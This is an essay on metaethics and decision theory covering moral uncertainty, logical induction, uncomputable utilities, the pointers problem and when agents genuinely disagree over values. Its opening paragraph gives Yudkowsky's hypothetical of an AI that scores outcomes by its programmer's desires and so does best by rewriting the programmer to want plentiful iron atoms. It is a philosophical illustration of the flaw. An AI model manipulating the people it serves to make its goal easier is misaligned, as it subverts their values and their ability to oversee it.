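His essay *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested summarizing the view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejects this with a story about an AI told to do what its programmer wants. The AI scores each future by how much of something it contains and how strongly the programmer desires that thing. Twenty units of something weakly desired score 20, and thirty units of something strongly desired score 60. If the first thing is hard to get, the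 AI does best by changing the programmer to strongly desire something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying plenty of it. People don't judge futures this way. If they did, they would be glad to be changed to want whatever is plentiful.

The essay then compares two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, one calculates 2 + 3, and the other calculates what it will itself display when you press those keys. The adding calculator would be wrong if it displayed 6, but the self-predicting one can't be wrong, because whatever it displays is the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks that people resemble the adding calculator. When they ask what they should do, they are asking something like how to save their people from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things, rather than what they will end up deciding.

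In the example of Carol and Dan, the calculation is the count of all one million cases, and its result is 48 per cent. Dan currently thinks the act is probably forbidden. If he instead used "permitted" to mean "whatever I now think is permitted", he could not be mistaken. He and Carol would not be contradicting each other, and neither would have any reason to check another case. A drug that made Dan approve of everything would change what is permitted in this sense, but it would not change the count.

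Ord's summary is better than "whatever I now think", since a fully informed person may disagree with what I think today. Whether Yudkowsky's story counts against it depends on whether "I" means me as I am now or me after someone has altered me. If the summary refers to the standards I have now, altering me later makes no difference, and the summary describes a fixed question. One reader suggested much the same remedy for the AI, defining the programmer's values by what was true before anyone switched the AI on. Yudkowsky says in his essay that no patch will save the AI's design, but this one at least removes the AI's reason to alter the programmer.

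Carol differs from Yudkowsky's picture of human beings in that she can state her rule and lacks only the answer. In the essay, the adding calculator can't inspect its own circuits. It is always working on a question that it can't print out and that is far too complicated to summarise. Someone in that position is uncertain both about what the calculation is and about its result.

### What logical induction guarantees

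If ideal coherence is out of reach, there should be a lower standard that separates good guesses about an unfinished calculation from bad ones. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one as a market. Each day a reasoner sets a price for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50 per cent. A theorem prover slowly announces theorems, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a strategy computable in *polynomial time*, which is roughly what computer scientists count as feasible.

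A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever. A trader who buys one share a day will make 50 cents on each once the theorem prover announces the result, so its total gain has no limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no feasible trader can exploit its prices. This weakens the ban on Dutch books so that it covers only strategies a limited opponent could find. The paper proves many consequences of this standard and constructs an algorithm that meets it.

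The probability that a logical inductor gives each statement converges over time, and in the limit the probabilities are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The inductor also learns patterns well before it can prove the cases. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high probability at about the time the program lists it, however long the proof. Where it finds no pattern, it uses frequencies. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, it gives each one about a 10 per cent probability of being 7. It also learns how statements constrain one another. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true but it is hard to tell which, the seven probabilities will eventually add up to about 3.

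Garrabrant and colleagues define a *logically uncertain variable* as a number that the axioms determine but that the reasoner may not have worked out. The share of harmful cases in Carol's list is an example. A logical inductor has an expected value for each such variable, and these expected values behave much like ordinary averages. An agent whose utility is defined by a computation could therefore estimate it this way and choose the act with the highest estimate.

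The theory gives Carol less guidance about what to believe today. Its guarantees are about the long run, often with no useful bound on how long that is. Someone could replace all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 with nonsense, and the whole sequence would still meet the criterion. The known algorithm is also hopelessly slow, and no one can direct it to work on a particular question. Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would account for the time and effort that thinking takes, and logical induction does not supply one. Carol needs such an extension to decide whether another thousand minutes of checking would be worthwhile. She may also want to ask what would follow if the share turned out to be 53 per cent, which is mathematically impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a logical inductor would handle such questions sensibly but have no proof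 that it does.

When the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which the criterion does not determine. Two logical inductors can therefore disagree about such a statement forever. Carol and Dan can resolve their disagreement, because checking all million cases would settle it. If the rule involved infinitely many cases, no amount of calculation might be enough.

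Logical induction also works the same way whatever the calculation is for. It would estimate which act causes the most suffering just as well as which act causes the least. It can help someone answer a question, but it doesn't give them a reason to ask that question instead of another.

### Does a utility function have to be computable?

Carol's rule is one that a computer could apply in full, even if she can't. Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), argues that rational preferences need not be like this. Demski's target is a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, a utility function assigns a number to each world, and a computer could work out that number to any desired accuracy. (Demski later said that bundling these claims together had made the view more extreme than it needed to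 be.)

The argument against requiring utility functions to be computable uses the example of a button that gives you 10 if you push it, on any day you like, and −10 if you never do. We can write a history as a string of digits, with 1 for the day you push the button and 0 for each day you don't. A program that reads the string from the beginning can output 10 when it reaches a 1. But if you never push the button, the program reads zeros forever and can never output −10, because the next digit might be a 1. A computable utility function must give nearly the same utility to two histories that agree for long enough. Here, a history in which you never push the button can agree for any number of days with one in which you eventually do, and their utilities still differ by 20. According to the reductive view, nobody can have this preference, although it seems easy enough to understand.

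Demski's alternative is Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns utilities to propositions and does not require complete worlds. To evaluate its prospects, the agent only needs a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pushing it, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0, then falls to about −3.3 after one day without a push, −6 after two days, and about −7.8 after three. These numbers are easy to calculate, even though no program could compute the underlying utility function. An agent free to choose would push the button on the first day and get 10.

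Demski goes further and suggests replacing the utility function with a logically uncertain variable, whose expected value the agent can keep revising in any way that a feasible trader can't exploit. Demski acknowledges that if there is some benefit in waiting, such an agent might put off pushing the button for ever, believing each day that it will probably get round to it. The belief is false, but it need not contradict anything the agent could ever prove.

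In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that it is a mistake to define human values over the finest details of physics, since people had values long before they had heard of quantum fields. But Kosoy does not think Jeffrey's framework solves this problem, because it doesn't specify what language the agent uses for its propositions or how the agent revises their utilities after an observation. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and would rather understand the computable ones first.

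Kosoy's most specific objection is that Demski's example works only because its probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and that the button gets pushed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. This process is easy to simulate day by day. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is the probability that a random program halts, a number called Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute, so the expected utility is as uncomputable as the utility function. A logical inductor would still have an estimate, but nothing guarantees that the estimate approaches the true value, because some programs run forever without any proof that they do.

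Kosoy adds that an agent with utilities like these may have no best plan. For example, if pushing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*, then pushing it a day later is always better, but never pushing it is the worst option.

Demski replies that the aim is to exclude as few human preferences as possible, and that an agent without a best plan can still try to limit its losses. His underlying worry is that people hold values framed in very different terms, such as those of classical economics and those of a hippie, and may never finish reconciling them. In that case, there may be no final list of things for a utility function to be about. Kosoy answers that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. On this view, we can learn how people reconcile such values by studying people, but no mathematical principle of rationality will predict it.

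Kosoy's argument about the button is the stronger one. The example shows that an uncomputable preference can be coherent, but it gives no reason to think that anybody has one. Carol's case doesn't depend on the example, since her rule is computable and she is still unsure of the result. Demski's other point, that an agent can act on its expectations without working out the value of a whole world, also holds for computable utility functions. Carol has to rely on this to make any decision before she finishes her two years of arithmetic.

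### Values about things in one's own model

Carol's list described each case completely, but people don't normally have such descriptions. They care about friends, forests and happiness, and they use what they see and hear to infer that these exist and how they are doing. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), calls such things *latent variables*, the parts of a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. He argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables.

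Human values also depend on what the variables really are, not just on what the person thinks they are. You may hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though you may never find out, and you would not be satisfied if a trick merely convinced you of it. Wentworth also gives the example of paying for a plaque with your name on it to leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removed the plaque just before the launch, you would not have got what you wanted, even if you never heard about it. People who think like this already treat their own view of how well things are going as an estimate of how well they are actually going.

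They can also act on such values without calculating the sum over the whole world. If your utility is a sum of terms, one for each person you care about, and your choice affects only your sister, you can compare the options by her term alone. Wentworth concludes that you can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that person.

Some latent variables may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, one of the inputs to this person's utility function is missing, and the calculation may have no result. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, the variables in someone's model correspond to in the world. Wentworth raises it because it affects an AI that tries to help. An AI that relies on the person's model may make poor predictions,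 but a better model may not include the things the person cares about.

Kosoy's review of Wentworth's essay observes that people have a range of hypotheses rather than one fixed model, and learn which are true, so they need a utility function that applies to every hypothesis they might come to accept. Kosoy proposes that a person starts with a loose picture of the world, which fixes what their values are about, and that each detailed hypothesis fills in that picture without contradicting it. This works well for someone who always allowed that there might be no ghosts. That person already has a utility for a world without ghosts, and learns that they don't exist just as Ann might learn that prawns can't suffer. Someone who never considered the possibility has to extend the old values to a case they did not cover. They might transfer their concern to the memory of the dead, or drop it, and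 the original calculation does not determine which.

Ghosts may be an extreme case, but Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world, which mention tables and people but not particles. This is why people can keep their values when physicists change their minds about what matter is made of. For example, people still care about their friends after learning that bodies are mostly empty space.

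### Which calculation is a person approximating?

All of this assumes that there is a particular calculation for a person's judgements to approximate. Carol has one because she can state her rule. Suppose that Dan can't state a rule and has never chosen a threshold. He looks at some cases and forms an impression. A rule that permits an act when fewer than 50 per cent of its cases are harmful fits all his past verdicts, but so does a rule with a threshold of 47 per cent. If 48 per cent of an act's cases are harmful, the first rule permits it and the second doesn't. Unless something about Dan makes one of these rules his, neither verdict on this act would be a mistake.

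We can't settle this by looking at how Dan is disposed to judge. He miscounts when he is tired, and he is lenient with his friends. If the calculation includes everything that influences his verdicts, then every verdict he gives is correct, just as every answer from the self-predicting calculator is. If it leaves out the tiredness and the favouritism, we need a reason to count their effects as errors, and we were already looking for such a reason.

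If a key sticks on a pocket calculator and it displays 6, we know that it has malfunctioned because its makers meant it to add. But nobody designed Dan to apply a rule. Yudkowsky says that evolution and culture caused people to have the moral question they have, but he treats that as separate from what would justify it. One of his readers raised the same difficulty at a lower level, asking whether the physical facts about a brain determine which computation it performs.

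Perhaps the right calculation is the one that Dan would accept after hearing every relevant argument. Ord raised a similar case with Yudkowsky. Mary now values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would bring her to value everyone's, and no others would change her mind. Ord asked whether her fixed question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present view and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that "should" probably refers to the view they would lead her to.

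This works for Mary because Ord stipulated that only one change was possible. Ord also asked about someone who would approve of a change to their values and, once changed, would approve of a further change that they would originally have rejected. Yudkowsky conceded that people who heard the same arguments in different orders might end up in "distinct attractors", or different stable positions. Somebody then has to decide which orders count, and which influences are arguments at all (a drug presumably isn't one). Yudkowsky accepted that this choice is itself a moral judgement, which others can challenge. Defining the right procedure as whichever one results from following it would not help, because a definition that refers to its own result, he wrote, "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything".

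Yudkowsky's account does not pick out one exact calculation for each person, and it is doubtful that any account could. But people can still be wrong, and we can look at which corrections Dan accepts. If he withdraws a verdict on learning that he miscounted, miscounting is a mistake by his own standards. If he has no answer when someone asks whether he meant 47 per cent or 50, perhaps nothing about him favours either. Suppose that everything about Dan, including the corrections he would accept, narrows his threshold only to somewhere between 45 and 55 per cent. An act with a harmful share of 43 per cent is then permitted on every version of his rule. Yet if he checks 100 cases and goes by the majority, he has about a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that it is forbidden. For the act with a share of 48 per cent, he would still have to choose a threshold even after checking all million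 cases.

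## When two agents count as disagreeing over values

Suppose Carol calls an act permitted and Dan calls it forbidden. If they are applying the same rule to the same list of cases, one of them has made a mistake. But if Dan's rule has a lower threshold than Carol's, each may have applied their own rule correctly. A listener could not tell which was true, because Carol and Dan would say the same things either way.

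In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky sets two conditions for a real disagreement. Both people must be talking about the same thing (a shared referent), and it must be possible for their beliefs about it to be wrong. When both conditions hold, one person can tell the other, "You are wrong about the thing we were both discussing." Without a shared referent, the two may still be in *conflict*, meaning that they cannot both get what they want. People can also disagree without conflict. Ann and Ben disagree about prawns, but they can order separate dinners.

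### Five ways to give opposite answers

Ann and Ben have the same fact-dependent utility function and differ only in how likely they think it is that prawns can suffer. Evidence about prawns could settle this, so they disagree by Yudkowsky's standard. But if "it is wrong to eat these" means that eating them has a lower expected utility than abstaining by the speaker's own probabilities, then Ben's claim that it is wrong and Ann's denial are both true. They disagree because there is a further question, whether eating the prawns is worse than abstaining given what prawns are really like, and its answer is the same for both of them.

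When Carol and Dan apply the same rule but have checked different parts of the list, they are both making claims about the proportion of harmful cases in the whole list. They could settle the matter by checking more cases or pooling their results. They disagree as much as two people who add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals.

Now suppose that Carol, whose rule permits an act only if fewer than 50 per cent of its cases are harmful, argues with Erin, whose threshold is 47. Strictly speaking, "permitted" refers to different things when Carol and Erin use it, but for most acts their rules give the same answer. If 40 per cent of an act's cases are harmful, both rules permit it. But if Erin checks a hundred cases at random, there is about a 9 per cent chance that she will find 47 or more harmful ones and call the act forbidden. She would then be wrong by her own rule, and Carol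 could show her this by checking more cases with her. It would be pedantic to deny that they disagree, because the right answer for this act is the same under both rules.

If 48 per cent of the cases are harmful, however, Carol still calls the act permitted and Erin still calls it forbidden after both have checked the whole list. They agree on every number, and each can see that the other has applied her own rule correctly. By Yudkowsky's conditions they no longer disagree, although they are in conflict if one decision has to bind them both. This assumes that their values consist only of the two thresholds. If Erin chose 47 for a reason, perhaps to leave a margin for cases she might have misjudged, Carol can ask whether that reason supports 47 rather than 49, and they again have a question to resolve.

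Some philosophers would still call this a disagreement. Faroldi (2021), in *Towards a Logic of Value and Disagreement via Imprecise Measures*, describes two utilitarians who have the same information and the same moral theory. One thinks that closing a circus to give its elephant a better life is worth firing all the employees, and the other does not. Faroldi represents each person's valuation of an outcome as a range. If one person's range is 5 to 6 and another's is −3 to 1, the ranges do not overlap, so the two completely disagree in Faroldi's sense. This is a useful measure of how far apart people are, but it does not identify anything that either of them could be wrong about.

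Finally, two sailors in the water reach a plank that will support only one of them. Each has a goal he would call "my survival". But "my" is an *indexical*, a word whose referent depends on who uses it, so the two goals concern different people. Either sailor might be wrong about his own goal, for instance about what would count as surviving, so error is possible without a shared referent. They may agree on all the facts, including that each would do best for himself by pushing the other off. A bargain, a coin toss or a fight could decide who gets the plank. Evidence and argument could help only with side questions, such as whether the plank might support two after all.

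Two agents with the same design don't necessarily share a subject either. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a machine that copies whatever object it receives. If one such machine receives a paperclip and another a pencil, they will pursue different goals with identical hardware. Indexicals can also make people seem to disagree when they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which people accept in some societies and condemn in others. If each judgement is only about the speaker's own society, both can be true.

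### The exchange between Chappell and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in answer to an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. The objection concerns a case in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. As Chappell understood Yudkowsky's account, Bob's statement is true if and only if Bob's own norms prohibit abortion. If they do, Sally has no reason to deny that they do, so it is hard to see how she can be disagreeing with him. Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

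Yudkowsky replied that we can't simply suppose this, because Bob can be wrong about what his own norms prohibit. He guessed that Chappell had pictured Bob's morality as a "flat, static list of valuations" that included the wrongness of abortion. This picture is the first premise of the simple model. Yudkowsky instead thought of Bob's morality as an unfinished calculation, and he listed several ways Bob could get the result wrong.

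Bob may have a fact wrong, such as believing that a fetus is aware of the world outside the womb. Correcting this might change only his instrumental values. He may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness, and understanding it better would then change the general rules he states about what matters for its own sake. There may be a sound moral argument he has never heard. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a guide to right and wrong without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the considerations on each side. Or he may believe that the word of God determines what is right, and would give up many of his moral beliefs if he stopped believing that. Bob could know every medical fact about abortion and still make most of these mistakes.

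Yudkowsky then imagines how Bob and Sally might describe their dispute if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Each thinks most people would come to share their view after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. Bob infers that they have a moral disagreement. Sally points out that they could be mistaken about this, since neither can inspect their own standards or work out everything that follows from them. Bob answers that their standards need not be identical. He is content to say they are asking the same question if their standards match "up to the third decimal place", or closely enough to give the same answer about abortion. Sally agrees to assume this until somebody proves otherwise. At least one of them must then be wrong about abortion, unless their standards differ in a way no argument could resolve, in which case both are wrong to think they disagree.

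Carol and Erin show why Sally's policy is sensible. Suppose that the acts they consider are spread evenly over every possible proportion of harmful cases, and that each woman checks a hundred cases for each act. They will give opposite verdicts on about 6 per cent of the acts. In about three quarters of these disputes, the two rules give the same verdict and one woman's sample has misled her, so they would usually be wrong to blame a dispute on their different thresholds. Misleading samples would cause a smaller share of the disputes if the women checked more cases or if their thresholds were further apart.

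Yudkowsky describes one machine that makes as many paperclips as it can and another that does the same with pencils. They act differently but disagree about nothing. They don't even disagree about which goal *should* direct a machine's actions, because, Yudkowsky argues, "should" has to refer to some standard, and these machines have none in common. He considers it an extreme claim to say of a fellow human being that "we are only different optimization processes", and warns against making it about people whose arguments you dislike. Even a psychopath shares a standard with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about other people.

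One reader objected that Yudkowsky would take the pill only because he already cares about others. Yudkowsky replied that he had imagined his ability to care as damaged, not missing, and that he would want to stay close to the rest of humanity. Another reader asked whether he would also take a pill to care *less* if he turned out to care more than most people do. These objections show that the test can establish little. Someone who would take the pill already has values that favour the change. If a person cares about nobody and sees no reason to start, they would refuse the pill and, under this test, be classed with the paperclip machine.

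Chappell replied in the discussion under the essay that he had meant only that Bob isn't wrong about his own norms in the case he was imagining, not that nobody can be wrong about theirs. In his view, Bob and Sally could still disagree even if one or both of them were impervious to rational argument, and he thought a theory that denied this had "a hefty bullet to bite". He liked the account of everyday disputes, but he thought Bob and Sally don't just happen to expect that they can persuade each other. According to Chappell, it is part of the concept of morality that its standards are common to all fully reasonable agents.

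Chappell added that human beings are not fully reasonable. Bob may cling to a view that contradicts his other beliefs, and perhaps only brain surgery would change his mind. Chappell would still say that Bob is mistaken. He doubted that Yudkowsky could say the same if Bob's morality is whatever Bob would believe after hearing various facts and arguments, and he asked exactly which empirical facts about Bob define that morality.

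A reader named Carl objected that a pencil-making machine could have a superhuman understanding of human ethics and still want only pencils. If Chappell calls the machine unreasonable for that, he seems to have built his own moral standards into the word "reasonable". Chappell replied that he doesn't define the word, but treats reasonableness as a basic notion that we cannot analyse further, and thinks some moral norms follow from it. He compared the machine with a *counterinductivist*, who expects the future to be unlike the past. Such an agent could update its probabilities perfectly and choose the best means to its ends, and still be unreasonable.

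This comparison supports part of Chappell's case. A counterinductivist who predicts that the sun will not rise tomorrow is wrong, and no argument from experience will persuade it, since it treats its past failures as a sign that it will succeed next time. So an agent can be impervious to argument and still be mistaken. Yudkowsky can accept this about Bob if something other than Bob's reaction to arguments fixes which question Bob is asking. But the counterinductivist is mistaken because its prediction and ours are about the same sunrise, and nothing comparable shows that the pencil machine and a human being are judging the same thing. Two agents who reason faultlessly from different standards are therefore a harder case than an agent who is merely stubborn. Yudkowsky has to say that the two do not disagree, while Chappell has to say that at least one of them is unreasonable, without being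 able to point to a mistake in its logic or its facts.

### Disagreement in attitude

Many philosophers have held that people can disagree morally without a common subject. Charles Stevenson, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, thought that moral disagreement was a clash of attitudes. If Jane is against eating meat and Eric is in favour, they are opposed whether or not there is any claim that she believes and he denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple version of this view, on which moral convictions are desires and two people disagree when their desires cannot both be satisfied. Such clashes often stem from a factual disagreement, as Ann and Ben's does, and may end when it is resolved. On this view, the paperclip and pencil machines also disagree, though they have no factual disagreement to resolve.

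A. J. Ayer also thought that moral statements express attitudes, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that a man who calls thrift a virtue and another who calls it a vice are not really disputing with each other, and he accepted the "paradoxical assertion" that nobody ever disputes about questions of value. Robbins and Friedman reached a similar conclusion from economics.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give a condition for disagreement that covers both beliefs and attitudes. Two people disagree only if each accepts something, such as a belief or a plan, and the demands of accepting one are rationally incompatible with the demands of accepting the other. They modelled this condition on the work of Allan Gibbard, who holds that people can disagree in their plans as well as in their beliefs. The condition also allows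 people to disagree with their past selves. For example, a man who wants to be a philosopher but wanted to be an astronaut as a boy disagrees, in a sense, with his younger self.

Plunkett and Sundell also take from John MacFarlane a distinction between disagreement as a state and disagreement as an activity. David Lewis and Hegel were in a state of disagreement about how to do philosophy, although Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born. People can also engage in the activity without being in the state. By Yudkowsky's conditions, Bob and Sally do this if they argue all evening but their standards have nothing in common.

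The sailors are a problem for the simple version of Stevenson's view. Their desires cannot both be satisfied, so on this view they disagree, even though each may think the other is behaving exactly as anyone would. Plunkett and Sundell's condition does not have this result, because they claim only that it is necessary for disagreement. One remedy is to compare plans that cover both positions. If each sailor's plan is "whichever of the two I am, I save myself", they have the same plan and agree about what to do, though they will fight over the plank. A passenger whose plan is that the older man should let go, whichever of them he is, disagrees with both sailors. The machines do not agree by this test, because one plans to make paperclips in any position and the other plans to make pencils. Yudkowsky's conditions do not distinguish the sailors from the machines, because neither pair has a shared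 referent.

Philosophers such as MacFarlane have also explored *assessor relativism*. On this view, "the act is permitted" expresses the same claim whoever says it, but whether the claim is true depends on the standards of the person assessing it. When 48 per cent of the cases are harmful, Carol and Erin disagree about the same claim, which Carol accepts and Erin rejects. Nobody judging by a single standard can say that they are both right. Yet each judges correctly by her own standard, so neither has made a mistake that the other could correct.

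### Arguing over which concept to use

People can disagree about something other than what their sentences literally mean. Suppose one person says a helium nucleus has one proton and another says it has two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. They still disagree, because one has implied that there is exactly one proton and the other that there are exactly two. Plunkett and Sundell use this example to show that disagreement doesn't prove that people's words have the same meaning.

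They think that many disputes over values are *metalinguistic negotiations*, in which people use a word in different ways and implicitly propose that everyone use it their way. Oscar tastes a chili and calls it spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes. They are negotiating how hot a chili must be to count as spicy, which matters to them because cooks stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy. In the same way, two people may know exactly what waterboarding involves and argue about whether it is torture. One counts any severe suffering inflicted to get information as torture, as the United Nations does. The other requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body, as the US Justice Department once did. Each says something true in his own sense of the word, but a good deal depends on which sense a court or a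 government adopts.

Carol and Erin could be doing the same thing. If they sit on a committee that must have one rule, they can each use "permitted" to press for their own threshold. There may even be a right answer about which threshold to use. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a biologist who calls a tomato a fruit and a chef who says it isn't one. In a biology class, the biologist's definition is objectively better because it groups things that belong together in nature. If Carol and Erin want the committee's rule to achieve a shared purpose, they disagree about an ordinary factual question, which threshold serves that purpose better, and are in the same position as Ann and Ben.

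If Carol and Erin share no such purpose, it is less clear what they are arguing about. Carol says that they should use 50 and Erin says that they should use 47, and we can ask whether they mean the same thing by "should". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that little has been gained if the original problem returns with the new word. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that basic terms such as "good" and "right" are perhaps the hardest for their analysis. Their main claim is only that a disagreement does not by itself show that people mean the same thing. The objection does not refute that claim, but it suggests that negotiation over words cannot by itself explain how people with no common standard disagree.

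### Moral Twin Earth

In 1952 the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who use "good" to praise people, as the missionary does, but apply it to those who collect the most scalps. Hare thought it obvious that the missionary and the cannibals disagree, and inferred that they mean the same thing by "good". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later built a more precise case against philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who thought that moral words refer to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of them.

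Moral Twin Earth is an imaginary planet much like ours. Its people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their decisions and to praise and blame one another, as we do. Suppose that the property regulating the use of "right" on Earth is maximising happiness, and that on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. An Earthling says that it is sometimes right to lie to make people happier, and a Twin Earthling says that it never is. On Boyd's theory, each makes a true claim about a different property, so they don't really disagree. But most people feel that they do. Chappell's essay *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) contrasts this with an older thought experiment about a planet where the stuff people call "water" is not H₂O. When we say that water is H₂O and they say that it isn't, nobody feels that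 we disagree, because the two words obviously refer to different substances.

Yudkowsky's account has much the same consequence as Boyd's, except that it looks to the calculation behind people's judgements rather than the cause of their current usage. If the people of both planets would reach the same view of lying after hearing every argument, they have been disagreeing all along. Otherwise, they are wrong to think they have a question in common, as Bob and Sally might be. The thought experiment doesn't settle which is true, because it specifies only how the two peoples use their words now.

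Defenders of theories like Boyd's can reply that all possible agents would converge on one morality if we idealised them enough. Chappell poses a dilemma for this reply. If idealising an agent means only making its views consistent and well informed, then different starting points will lead to different moralities. If it also means making the agent's values correct, then we must already know which morality is correct, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs every possible agent to converge, but Yudkowsky does not, since he accepts that the paperclip machine never will. His claim is about human beings, and whether they would converge depends on what they are like.

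Chappell's own view implies that either the Earthling or the Twin Earthling is wrong about lying. He then has to explain how both planets' words came to refer to the same standard when neither planet's usage follows it reliably. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, discusses how much this depends on the theory of what gives a concept its content. Some philosophers interpret people in the way that makes as many of their beliefs as possible true, which tends to imply that the two planets are talking about different things. Robert Williams instead interprets people in the way that makes them as rational as possible, and uses this to argue that moral disagreement is real. Dogramaci criticizes both arguments but defends the commonsense view that there are moral facts. On any of these theories, the feeling that the planets disagree is only one piece of evidence about what their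 words mean.

The other views can accept that feeling more easily. On Stevenson's view, the two peoples disagree because their attitudes to lying clash, and on Gibbard's, because their plans clash. An assessor relativist will say that they disagree about a single claim, which is true by one people's standards and false by the other's. Plunkett and Sundell would say that they disagree about which concept people should use to decide how to live, and that they disagreed about this before either planet had heard of the other. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the feeling is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

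The feeling that the two peoples disagree is probably partly right, since both use "right" to settle what to do and they would settle it differently. But conflicting plans are enough to explain that, so the case does not show that the word refers to the same thing for both peoples. The case counts against Yudkowsky's conditions only if we take them to cover everything that people call disagreement, not if we take them as a test of whether one person could show another to be wrong.

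*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a book by Timothy Williamson, raises a further difficulty. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything about what is right in our sense and in theirs, and still have to decide which standard to consult. More knowledge of either kind wouldn't help, because judging by either standard would only lead back to that standard. A human might therefore be unsure which standard to live by, whereas the paperclip machine would not, since it already has a goal and no doubts about it. The visitor's uncertainty is another unfinished calculation if their own values would favour one standard after enough thought, but otherwise they can only choose.

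### What the simple model misclassifies

In the simple model, people can differ only in their probabilities or their utilities, and they have nothing to discuss if they differ in their utilities. The table compares how this model and the other two approaches classify the five pairs.

| Who differs | Shared referent and possible error | Clash of desires or plans | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, over prawns | Disagreement | Clash that evidence could end | Different beliefs, if it describes outcomes fully |
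| Carol and Dan, with one rule | Disagreement | Clash that calculation could end | Different values |
| Carol and Erin, at 40 per cent | Disagreement for practical purposes | Clash that calculation could end | Different values |
| Carol and Erin, at 48 per cent | Conflict only | Clash that remains | Different values |
| The two sailors | Conflict only | Desires clash, plans may agree | Different values |

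The simple model is right that Carol and Erin have different values, but they may still have something to discuss. At 40 per cent, they would reach the same verdict if they finished checking. The model is entirely wrong about Carol and Dan, because an agent that already knows its own utilities has no estimates of them to compare. Even for Ann and Ben, the model is right only if it lists "eating prawns that can suffer" and "eating prawns that cannot" as separate outcomes. If it lists only "eating prawns", it treats their different estimates as different tastes.

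An exchange between two readers in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay shows how hard it can be to classify a real dispute. One reader did not eat steak because they were unsure what their own morality implied about it. They thought it reasonable to suppose that cows feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans or experiments on cattle could bring everyone to agree. The other replied that they accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. So the two were not in Ann and Ben's position, and on the simple model they had nothing left to discuss. But the second reader added that they would eat creatures that can feel but not creatures that are intelligent, and that even with the former it depended on what they were used to. The first reader could still have asked whether habit is a good reason to eat an animal.

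## Whether agreement theorems extend from beliefs to values

Ann and Ben differ over prawns because they give different probabilities to a fact. If they reason perfectly and started from the same probabilities, they can't talk it over and then agree to disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's probability before any evidence, and a posterior is the probability after conditioning on the evidence. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Several writers have since asked whether a similar argument applies to people's values.

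### How exchanging opinions brings people together

Suppose a friend picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random, and Ann and Ben want to know whether it is one of the end numbers, 1 or 4. The friend tells Ann whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and tells Ben only whether it is 4. The number is 1. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so her probability that it is an end number is 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his probability is 1/3.

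Ann and Ben can each work out the other's opinion before they speak. Ben knows that Ann's is 1/2 because it would be 1/2 whichever half the friend had named, and Ann knows Ben's because she can tell that he has heard "not 4". So people can know each other's opinions and still differ. But Ben doesn't know whether Ann knows his opinion. As far as he knows, the number could be 3, and then she would think that it might be 4 and that he might be certain of it.

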